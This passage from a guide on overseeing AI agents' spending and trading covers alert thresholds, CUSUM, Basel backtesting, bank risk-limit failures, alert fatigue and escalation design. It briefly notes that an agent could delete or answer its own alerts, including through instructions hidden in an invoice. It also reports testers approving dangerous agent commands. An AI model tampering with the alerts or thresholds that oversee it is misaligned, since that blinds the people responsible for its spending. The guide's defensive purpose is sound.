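But a re-arm level can also hide a worsening loss. Suppose the account's loss reaches 10.2%, shrinks to 8.3%, grows to 13%, shrinks to 8.4% and grows to 14%. The loss has passed 10% three times, but the portfolio manager gets only the first message because the loss never shrank to 8%. A manager who decided to wait after that message would not know that the account had since come close to the 15% step twice. The program should keep counting crossings while the alert is off, and report the count and the worst loss in a daily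 summary.

Silence after the first alert is more dangerous with spending than with investment losses, because an account that hovers around a 10% loss stays at about that loss, while an agent that hovers around $150 an hour spends another $150 every hour. Suppose the purchasing agent has a fault that makes it spend $160 and $140 in alternate hours, and its hourly alert re-arms at $100. The office manager gets one message, assumes an order of printer supplies caused it, and gets no more messages from that alert while the agent spends $3,600 a day. For burn rate, the program should repeat the message at a fixed interval, perhaps every two hours, until spending falls to the re-arm level.

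### Thresholds passed in turn

Each step needs its own re-arm level, so that a 10% alert that has already gone off can't block the 15% alert. The 15% message should also give the date of the 10% crossing, so that readers can see how quickly the loss grew. A healthy trading account that has just reached a 10% loss has about a 26% chance of reaching 15% within 20 trading days, but only a 2.5% chance within five.

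A fast fall could come from a fault or a market shock. Either way, the portfolio manager has little time to respond, since at the same pace the account would reach a 20% loss a week later.

### Counting separate crossings

One crossing is weak evidence, but several separate ones can be strong. Suppose 1% of normal days cross a given level, which is about $293 for the purchasing agent. Over 20 normal days, the chance of no crossings is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%. That leaves about a 1.7% chance of two or more. The chance of three or more is only about 0.1%.

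If the agent's average drifts up to $240, it crosses $293 on about 9% of days and has a 56% chance of crossing at least twice in 20 days. The number of crossings is therefore much more informative than any single crossing.

The 1.7% applies to one fixed 20-day period. A program that checks the latest 20 days every morning has many more chances to find two crossings close together. Over 250 days, a healthy agent has about a 30% chance of triggering that rule at least once. A firm can accept this risk if the response takes little effort, such as asking the office manager to explain both purchases, but a single alert from this rule would be a poor reason to shut the agent down.

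Counting crossings also works over longer periods. As calculated earlier, a healthy trading account has a 21% chance of touching a 10% loss in a quarter, compared with 75% for the account of an agent that trades too often. If the quarters are independent and the baseline resets each time, the healthy account touches a 10% loss in at least three of four quarters about 3% of the time, and the faulty one about 74% of the time. By then, however, the overtrading has cost the client $200 a day for most of a year, so this count is better as a check on other alerts than as the main defence.

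### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank regulators use a count like this to decide whether a bank's risk model is sound. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank's model to calculate each day's value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and place the model in a green, amber or red zone.

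A sound model should produce two or three exceptions a year. The table gives the chance that a model falls in each zone, based on the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last three columns are for faulty models, where losses exceed the model's calculated figure on 2%, 3% or 5% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (1%) | 2% of days | 3% of days | 5% of days |
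|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee considered a single cut-off but decided against it, because no number of exceptions made it rare both to reject a sound model and to accept a flawed one. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of sound models. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of sound models but accept 37.5% of models that produce exceptions on 3% of days. The amber zone is for results that either a sound or a flawed model could plausibly produce, and the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information before the supervisor acts on them.

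The bank's capital requirement includes a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions. It is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must document and explain every exception, even in the green zone. A day counts as an exception if its result or value-at-risk figure is missing. A firm could sensibly apply this rule to its agents by counting any day with missing billing data as an exception.

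The test is slow and lenient. After a full year, a model that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of being in the green zone. Supervisors can accept this because the bank may use the model for years, but a firm with a faulty purchasing agent would want to know sooner.

The guidance allows for other sample sizes. The amber zone starts at the lowest number for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer, and the red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 60 days of the purchasing agent's spending and a level of $293, amber would start at two crossings and red at five. An agent that had drifted to $240 a day would be in the red zone about two thirds of the time and in the green zone only 2% of the time. However, 60 days of drift would cost $2,400, and a faster method is available.

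### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

Counting ignores how far each day was above or below the level. A day of $290 adds nothing to the count, just like a day of $150. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the amounts instead, so it can detect a small, lasting rise even if no single day looks unusual. Factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment.

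To set it up for the purchasing agent, the firm chooses the rise it wants to detect, here from $200 to $240 a day. The reference value is halfway between them, at $220. Each day, the program takes the previous score, adds the day's spending and subtracts $220. If the result is below zero, the program sets the score to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + today's spending − $220)

On a normal $200 day, the score falls by $20, but never below zero, so weeks of low spending can't offset the rise from a later fault. On an average day with the fault, the score rises by $20. The program sends an alert when the score reaches a set limit, commonly five standard deviations, which is $200 here.

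The table shows an invented run of ten days after the fault begins, starting from a score of zero.

| Day | Spending | Difference from $220 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $235 | +$15 | $15 |
| 2 | $262 | +$42 | $57 |
| 3 | $208 | −$12 | $45 |
| 4 | $251 | +$31 | $76 |
| 5 | $244 | +$24 | $100 |
| 6 | $219 | −$1 | $99 |
| 7 | $268 | +$48 | $147 |
| 8 | $236 | +$16 | $163 |
| 9 | $256 | +$36 | $199 |
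| 10 | $221 | +$1 | $200 |

The most expensive day cost $268, which is below even the $280 warning level from the two-standard-deviation rule. But the score reaches $200 on day 10, by which time the fault has cost $400.

This is a typical result. With these settings, CUSUM takes about ten days on average to detect the drift and gives a false alarm about once every 465 days. A single-day alert with the same false-alarm rate would need a threshold of about $314, which the faulty agent would take about 32 days on average to cross. By then, the fault would have cost more than $1,200.

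Comparing the month's total with the amount expected by each date, as in the previous section, catches this drift by about day 9 if it starts on the 1st. If the drift starts on the 16th, the total already includes random variation from the first half of the month, so the excess would take about 17 days to stand out. The month ends and the total resets to zero before then. CUSUM takes about ten days no matter when the fault begins, provided the program carries the score over between months.

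The method depends on knowing the normal average. If the firm grows and ordinary spending rises to $220 a day, the score no longer tends to fall, and false alarms occur about every 38 days. As with the month's total, the program also has to allow for approved purchases such as the $2,400 licence. CUSUM can't replace a burn-rate alert, because a program that updates the score once a day can't catch a loop spending $300 an hour until the day is over.

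After each alert, someone has to investigate and set the score back to zero. If it reaches $200 again ten days later, the office manager probably didn't fix the fault.

### Why crossings cluster in turbulent markets

The counting rules so far assume that daily results are independent, but in markets they often aren't. Bad news tends to arrive over several days, and investors who have borrowed money may have to sell after a fall, which pushes prices down further. The four market-wide trading halts of March 2020 all came within ten days, after almost seven years without one under the same rules.

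On a normal day, the trading agent has a 1% chance of losing more than about 2.33%. If turbulence doubles the daily standard deviation to 2%, that chance rises to about 12%. The chance of two or more such days in 20 then rises from 1.7% to about 72%, even though the agent is working exactly as before.

To check for this, the portfolio manager can see whether the market, or other accounts with similar holdings, fell on the same days. The program can also divide each day's loss by the recent standard deviation. In the turbulent month, a 2.33% loss is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

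That adjustment helps find faults, but the firm should keep the original thresholds for actual losses and use the adjusted figure only to help explain a crossing. A 15% loss is just as large for the client when the market is turbulent. The agent might also have made the account more volatile by taking larger positions, and dividing by the new standard deviation would hide this. Two banks lost billions of dollars after they began relying on a more reassuring measure instead of the one that was giving warnings.

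### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

The Chief Investment Office at JPMorgan invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will fail to repay. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012.

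Senior people knew about some of the breaches. In January, the office's trades pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days. Notices went to top executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, who approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. Meanwhile, the office rushed to introduce a new value-at-risk model, which cut its reported risk by about half at the end of the month. That ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

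Another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager at the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was close to the actual loss, partly by luck, but the disagreement between the two measures was already a reason to examine the trades before accepting the lower figure.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, a private firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, defaulted in March 2021. The bank had provided Archegos with leverage, so it would bear the loss if the shares Archegos had bet on fell and Archegos couldn't pay. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned from outside lawyers, describes breaches that went on for about a year.

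The bank had two main limits for Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank might lose in a default, leaving out the most extreme 5% of outcomes. By August 2020, potential exposure was almost $530 million. The other was a $250 million limit on the loss in a simulated market crash. The simulated loss reached $828 million on 22 July 2020, and from then on Archegos was over the crash limit almost every week until it defaulted.

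A risk team inside the business that served Archegos and a separate credit risk department were responsible for watching these limits, and both saw the breaches. Both had come to distrust the potential-exposure figures after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but the crash test, which used a different method, produced the same warning.

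At the end of August, Archegos's exposure in the bank's "Severe Equity Crash" scenario was nearly three and a half times the limit. The business argued for switching to a milder scenario called "Bad Week", on the grounds that Archegos held large, easily traded stocks and that the bank could end its contracts on any day. The credit risk department agreed to the switch, but on 1 September exposure under the milder scenario was still nearly twice the limit.

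More allowances followed. In the autumn, the business and the credit risk department twice asked for a temporary increase in the crash exposure that a British unit of the bank would accept, and a senior risk officer approved it without comment. In December, the bank finished moving Archegos's contracts to another British unit, and Archegos immediately exceeded the $800 million that unit would accept. Early in 2021, the credit risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating, yet the bank raised the client's limits to $50 million for potential exposure and $500 million for crash exposure. The potential-exposure increase needed a special exception because the bank's own guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with the new rating.

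Some employees did object. A credit risk analyst told his supervisor that the business's risk team was understaffed and run by a salesperson. The head of that team had spent several years covering Archegos in a sales role. When the analyst and the supervisor followed up, the team told them it was making progress. In February 2021, the credit risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in collateral, but the business answered that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

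A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and didn't return to the subject for almost six months. In March 2021 it set a timetable of a few weeks, which was too late. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer were told on the evening of 24 March, two days before the bank declared Archegos in default. Neither could recall having heard of Archegos before. Credit Suisse concluded that its systems had identified the risk but its staff had failed to act.

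These two cases can't show how often breaches lead to large losses, because investigators study disasters and not the many breaches that end without one. Obeying the limits also might not have prevented every loss. But at both banks, raising a limit or changing a measure made the breaches look smaller without reducing the risk, and a firm that runs agents can easily do the same.

### When to tell someone else

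The overseer should handle the first crossing, but repeated crossings should also go to someone who didn't make the earlier decisions. An office manager who approved a purchase last week has a reason to find this week's similar purchase acceptable. For the purchasing agent's $293 level, the firm could use the counts calculated above.

| Crossings in the latest 20 days | Chance in any fixed 20 normal days | Response |
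|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | The office manager checks the purchases |
| At least two | 1.7% | The office manager writes an explanation for each |
| At least three | 0.1% | The firm's director decides whether the agent continues |

A healthy agent would reach the director only about once in 30 years of daily checks, if spending on different days is independent. For the trading agent, the second person should be someone whose pay doesn't depend on keeping the client or on the agent's profits. The count should come with a note on how the wider market moved, or every turbulent month will produce a false escalation.

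Time should also trigger escalation. Archegos's breaches rarely ended, so a rule that counted only new crossings could have treated months over the limit as one event. If a threshold is still crossed after an agreed period, such as two working days for the purchasing agent, the matter should go to the next person even if nothing new has happened.

### Who may raise a threshold

Repeated crossings sometimes justify raising the threshold. If the firm hires more people and its normal spending rises to $240 a day, the $293 alert will go off needlessly about every two weeks, and an office manager who gets too many such alerts may stop checking them. The risk is that someone raises the threshold just because the alerts are inconvenient.

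The agent must never be able to change its own threshold. The overseer should be able to lower it at any time, but raising it after a crossing should require the agreement of a second person responsible for the money. If the firm is too small to have one, the overseer can at least write down the reason and wait a day before raising it. The trading agent's portfolio manager should have to ask the client before raising a loss level the client has agreed to.

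The second person should see an explanation of the crossings first. Similarly, the Basel Committee lets a bank disregard an exception in certain cases where a separate capital charge already covers the loss, but only if the bank documents the cause and the supervisor doesn't object. A temporary increase should have an end date, after which the old level returns automatically.

Replacing a measure should need the same approval as raising a threshold, since it can have the same effect. A firm with good reason to distrust the old measure can run both measures for a few months and investigate any large difference. At Credit Suisse, this would have meant continuing to report the severe crash scenario beside the milder one.

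The program should also keep counting crossings of the old level, so that the director can check whether the reason for the change holds up. Suppose the director accepts that new staff explain the purchasing agent's higher spending, and raises the alert from $293 to $333. If average spending has settled at $240 and varies as before, the agent should still pass $293 on about five or six of the next 60 days. If it passes $293 on 20 of them, the new staff don't explain all of the increase, and the director should look at the purchases again.

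## Preventing alert fatigue

An office manager can put up with one needless alert every two weeks, but a firm with many agents gets far more. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, the firm gets an average of 10 a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 2.5 hours. Even if the agents' alarms are independent, about one working day a month will bring 16 or more, which take at least four hours to check.

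Alert fatigue is when people respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after receiving many alerts, most of them unimportant. Researchers have proposed several causes. People may learn to distrust alerts that are usually false, they may receive more alerts than they have time to think about, or they may stop noticing a message that always looks the same. A firm needs to know which of these is happening, because redesigning the message won't help an overseer who distrusts alerts because most of them are false.

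### Distrust after false alarms

People tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be real. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how people responded when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

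Matching works badly when the person cannot tell real alarms from false ones. At the 9% precision calculated earlier, the overseer of the 1,000 agents gets about 11 alerts a day, and roughly one is real. An overseer who opened a random 9% of them would find a real fault about once every 12 days, instead of almost every day by opening them all.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in total, who did several tasks at once, including a quality check with an alarm system. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm before responding. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most students left a significant number unanswered.

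Participants in the second experiment ignored far fewer alarms when they could look at the underlying data, although looking took time away from another task. This held when checking took more effort, but adding another task affected the result. A direct link from each alert to the purchase records should therefore make an overseer less likely to ignore the alert, though the effect may be smaller on a busy day.

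False alarms don't always make people less likely to respond to warnings. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. Some earlier driving studies also found similar response rates despite different numbers of false alarms. But drivers can usually see the road for themselves, while an overseer may have no other sign that an agent is overspending.

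### Too many alerts at once

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared overload with habituation as possible causes of alert fatigue, using the records of 112 family clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a vaccine was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings.

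Clinicians' workload made no measurable difference to how often they accepted reminders. Those with more patient visits than the median accepted 21.8%, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But after adjusting for other differences between clinicians, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

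Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than running a trial, so the extra reminders may not have caused the whole difference. Clinicians who get many reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients, and may have good reasons to postpone a routine test. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of the reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from alert fatigue. Even so, a firm whose overseer gets five alerts about one purchase should probably cut the repeats before it reduces the overseer's other work.

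Most other hospital evidence also suggests that large numbers of alerts cause problems. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four were mixed. Staff sometimes disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier ones had worn nurses out.

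Ancker and colleagues cite older research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of medication alerts. High override rates don't prove fatigue, because many overrides are justified. If 91% of spending alerts are false, an overseer who checks every one carefully will dismiss 91% of them. To detect fatigue, the firm has to check whether any of the dismissed alerts were real.

### Messages that always look the same

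People can also stop noticing a familiar message even when it is important. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. About a third of the warnings listed one of these.

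BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, describes a three-week study in which 55 students saw a warning that always looked the same and 47 saw one whose appearance kept changing. By the end, students in the first group were following the warnings much less often. The decline was much slower in the second group, and people followed the varied warnings 20% more of the time.

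Since most of the warnings were harmless, some of the decline could have come from distrust. But the researchers drew the permissions at random for both groups, so the difference between the groups suggests that appearance matters too.

Evidence from everyday work is less consistent. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which people's attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds after three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, because people can recognise a text they have already read in less than 15 seconds. Skimming becomes dangerous when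 the amount in the message has changed and the reader doesn't notice.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

The main published targets for how many alarms one operator at a chemical plant or refinery should receive come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the targets from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, which has since had a fourth edition.

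The target for each plant operator's console is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, which gives the operator time to assess the alarm, act on it and see the plant respond. An average of more than two in ten minutes is poor. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which is more than an operator can manage, and the flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

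Real plants were far from these targets when the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared them with the EEMUA recommendations:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

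These limits are too generous for spending alerts. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, an overseer with no other duties could handle at most 32 in an eight-hour day, and the office manager has many other duties. The targets also have a limited scientific basis. Emerson, a maker of control systems, explains that they come largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the documents. The IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them. A firm can still use the same reasoning to set its own limit, based on how long its overseers need for each alert.

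A low alarm rate doesn't make the remaining alarms useful. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, argues that effective alarms depend on the right choices rather than on reaching a specific number. A bank trader once dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click, and the most important one was missing its figure.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order for 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which explains why it fined the firm, describes what happened next.

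At 8:56 a.m., the trader received a single pop-up containing 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every warning that allowed it, and overrode them without scrolling down. The trader could not override 65 warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor. Those blocks stopped $248 billion of the order.

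One of the warnings should have shown the value of the whole basket. Because some market data was missing, it instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The missing data had also caused another field to show minus 58,000,000, which looked like the amount the trader expected. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

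The people monitoring the orders didn't catch the mistake either. Within about six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts for individual orders above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave. The desk covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order, and did not escalate the alerts. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order.

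Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000.

One incident can't show how much alert fatigue contributed to the error. The trader may have been used to clicking through such pop-ups, but a list of 711 warnings would be hard for anyone to use, even the first time. It is clearer that a block on the total value would have worked where the warnings failed. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and the London desk added one, set at $4 billion, within two weeks of the error.

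### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do think about some decisions, though a user can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

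An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have worked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a request that nearly everyone approves is a weak safeguard for a large payment.

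Experience seems to have a similar effect. More experienced users of Anthropic's agent are more likely to approve everything automatically (see the first section). The company now reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

Approval requests differ from loss alerts because the agent has to wait for an answer, which gives an impatient user a reason to click "yes". An overseer who is impatient with loss alerts can leave them unread. None of the studies in this section measured how people respond to repeated spending or loss alerts, so a firm can't use the 97% and 5% figures to predict how an office manager will behave, but the figures are a reason to test its own overseers.

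### Removing the worst alerts first

Removing the right alerts helps with both distrust and overload. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the load.

Suppose the 1,000 agents produce 300 false alarms in a 30-day month, and 20 agents with irregular purchases cause half of them. Changing the thresholds for only those 20 could remove up to 150 false alarms without making faults harder to catch in the other 980. Raising every threshold would make faults harder to catch in all 1,000. Removing a low warning level can also help when people ignore most of its messages, as the earlier experiments on graded alarms showed.

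An operator can shelve an alert that will be a nuisance only briefly, such as one triggered by a week of planned equipment purchases. Shelving, a method used in control rooms, hides an alert for a limited time and then restores it automatically. This is safer than switching the alert off because nobody has to remember to switch it back on. While an alert is shelved, the firm should keep the cap in place and list the alert where a second person can see it.

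Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each person ignores and stops sending them, but only single-site studies have shown that this is feasible. Used for spending alerts, such software could suppress ones that matter. If an office manager has stopped reading alerts about subscription renewals, the program will stop sending them, including the one about a duplicate software licence.

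### Grouping and routing

When a supplier raises its prices, 40 agents may pass their thresholds on the same morning. Checking 40 separate alerts at 15 minutes each would take ten hours. Checking a single message that names the supplier and lists the agents might take half an hour. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a hospital worker asked for this kind of grouping, with one alert when all of a patient's blood tests are back.

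Citigroup's pop-up shows how grouping can go wrong. It combined 711 warnings but gave no total. A grouped spending alert should begin with the combined amount, followed by the agents with the largest excess. If 39 agents have each overspent by about $30 and one has overspent by $900, the last one probably has a different problem and needs its own alert.

An earlier mistake at Citigroup shows why it helps to link related alerts. In May 2018, a client's transfer required the bank to buy and sell the same number of shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring software didn't connect the two rejections or rank them by size. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

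Ranking alerts by severity helps only if few get the top rank. The process industry recommends making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At the plants in the table above, 35% were high priority, so the label did little to help operators decide where to start. A firm can rank spending alerts by how much more money the agent could lose before someone stops it, and put the lowest-ranked ones in a daily report.

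Each alert should also go to someone who knows the agent's work and can stop the agent. Splitting ten alerts a day between two people halves each person's share, but checking them still takes 2.5 hours in total. Splitting them by subject may reduce that total, because someone who buys software every week can judge a renewal faster than someone who doesn't. Anyone covering during holidays needs the same knowledge. At Citigroup, for example, the alerts went to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders.

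### Writing a message people can act on

An alert is more useful when it shows the likely fault, what will happen if nobody acts, and the decision to make. For example, an office manager might receive this message: "The purchasing agent has spent $680 today instead of its usual $200. Three identical orders of printer supplies within an hour account for $480 of this. A fourth order will go out at 3 p.m. unless someone pauses the agent." A message that reads only "Daily spending threshold exceeded" looks the same every time and doesn't include the cause.

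These details should come from payment records, not from the agent. The program should also label a suspected cause as a guess. A confident but wrong explanation could lead the manager to dismiss a real fault.

Messages that start with the unusual fact will differ from one alert to the next, which may reduce habituation as the changing warnings did in Vance and colleagues' experiment. This variation is also more useful than changing colours at random. Timing also matters. Hospital staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. A mild spending alert can wait until the office manager sits down to review purchases, but an alert about an agent repeating transactions in a fast loop needs to go out immediately.

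### Setting a limit for each overseer

A firm can work out how many alerts to allow from the time its overseer has. An office manager with 30 minutes a day for alerts that take 15 minutes each can handle two a day. If 1,000 agents raise 10 false alarms a day, the firm needs either five people with that much time or a daily false-alarm rate of 0.2% per agent instead of 1%.

A lower false-alarm rate makes the alert slower to catch real faults. If every agent spends like the purchasing agent, the $293 threshold from the previous section gives a 1% false-alarm rate, and a 0.2% rate needs a threshold of about $315. If a fault raises an agent's average spending to $320 a day, the $293 threshold catches it on the first day 75% of the time and the $315 threshold 55% of the time. Within two days, the figures are 94% and 80%. The fault costs $120 a day, so the firm can probably accept the delay. For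 a fault that costs $300 an hour, it should keep a separate burn-rate alert and accept the extra checking.

The program should never enforce the limit by discarding alerts. If it stops after two messages, the third could have reported the day's only real fault. The program should send the most serious alerts first, list the rest with their total value, and pass the list to a second person. If this happens more than occasionally, the firm needs to improve the thresholds or give more people time to check alerts.

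### Signs that the alerts are failing

Most of the warning signs appear in records the firm already has:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents cause most of the alerts | Thresholds don't fit those agents | Change their thresholds |
| Alerts stay open for more than a day | Overload, or nobody is responsible | Name one person for each alert |
| The overseer closes alerts within seconds | Distrust, habituation or an easy decision | Recheck a sample of closed alerts |
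| More than about 5% of alerts have top priority | Poor ranking | Rank by possible further loss |
| People mute alerts or filter them into a folder | Too many false or repeated alerts | Ask which ones they hide, and why |
| The firm learns of faults from invoices | Missed alerts, or thresholds too high | Check whether an alert went out |

A lack of complaints about alerts doesn't by itself mean the alerts are useful. One hospital worker said staff had no alert fatigue because their system's alerts were so unhelpful that nobody relied on them.

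The most direct check is to plant a test, as Anthropic did. The firm sends the overseer a realistic alert about an invented purchase and records whether they open it, recognise the problem and report it in time. Overseers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when.

Ten tests over three months are enough to reveal a large decline. An overseer who catches 90% of faults has about a 7% chance of missing three or more of the ten, while one who catches only half has about a 95% chance. Three misses would therefore be a good reason to review the alerts. The tests would take about 2.5 hours, as long as the 1,000 agents' false alarms take in a day.

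## Deciding what happens after an alert

A firm can lose money while an overseer who has read an alert looks for the right control, and some alerts at night will go unread. The firm should therefore write down the whole response in advance, from who receives the alert to who may restart the agent.

### From message to decision

The first person to receive an alert should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone else. For the purchasing agent, that person is the office manager. An urgent alert at night has to be a phone call or a loud notification, because an email won't be read until morning.

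A delivered message may still be unread, so the office manager confirms receipt by pressing a button in it. Confirming stops the program from contacting the next person, but it should also start a second timer. If the office manager confirms at 2:31 a.m. and falls asleep again, the program should contact the firm's director 15 minutes later.

The agent must not be able to confirm an alert or decide what happens next. An agent that collects invoices from the office manager's email could also delete an alert sent there or reply to it, by mistake or because of instructions hidden in an invoice. People should confirm alerts and send their decisions through an app or phone line that the agent can't use.

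A longer contact list helps less than it seems to. If the office manager and the director each answer half of night calls within 15 minutes, independently of each other, neither answers in that time on one night in four. Adding a third person with the same odds reduces that to one in eight, but all three may be away on the same public holiday, so the firm still has to decide what the agent may do while nobody answers.

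Here is a complete alert for the purchasing agent, for a fault that costs $300 an hour:

> URGENT: The purchasing agent has spent $150 in 30 minutes. It usually spends about $4.
>
> Sent: Tuesday 9 June, 2:30 a.m., to the office manager. Payment records are complete up to 2:30 a.m.
>
> What happened: 30 payments of $5 to one data supplier, a minute apart, for files with the same name.
>
> Possible cause (a guess): the agent doesn't register that the download has finished.
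>
> This month: $1,750 spent, with a cap of $7,500.
>
> Already done: software has limited the agent to $30 an hour.
>
> If nobody decides: the agent will spend up to $15 more, and software will pause it at 3:00 a.m.
>
> Choose one: pause now, keep the $30 limit until 8 a.m., or restore normal spending. [Buttons]
>
> Next contact: the director, at 2:45 a.m. [Link to the payment records]

Without the time of the last complete record, the office manager might mistake an old total for the current one. A fixed template is safer than asking a language model to write the message. If the model's fees came from the same account as the agent's, the alerts would stop when the account ran out of money.

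### When nobody answers

In this example, the fault starts at 2 a.m., the alert goes out at 2:30, and the office manager reads it at 8. The table compares what the agent could do in the meantime.

| Default after the alert | Cost of the fault by 8 a.m. | Effect if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $1,800 | None |
| Slow to $30 an hour | $315 | Small purchases continue, large ones wait |
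| Slow, then pause at 3 a.m. | $165 | Most purchases wait until morning |
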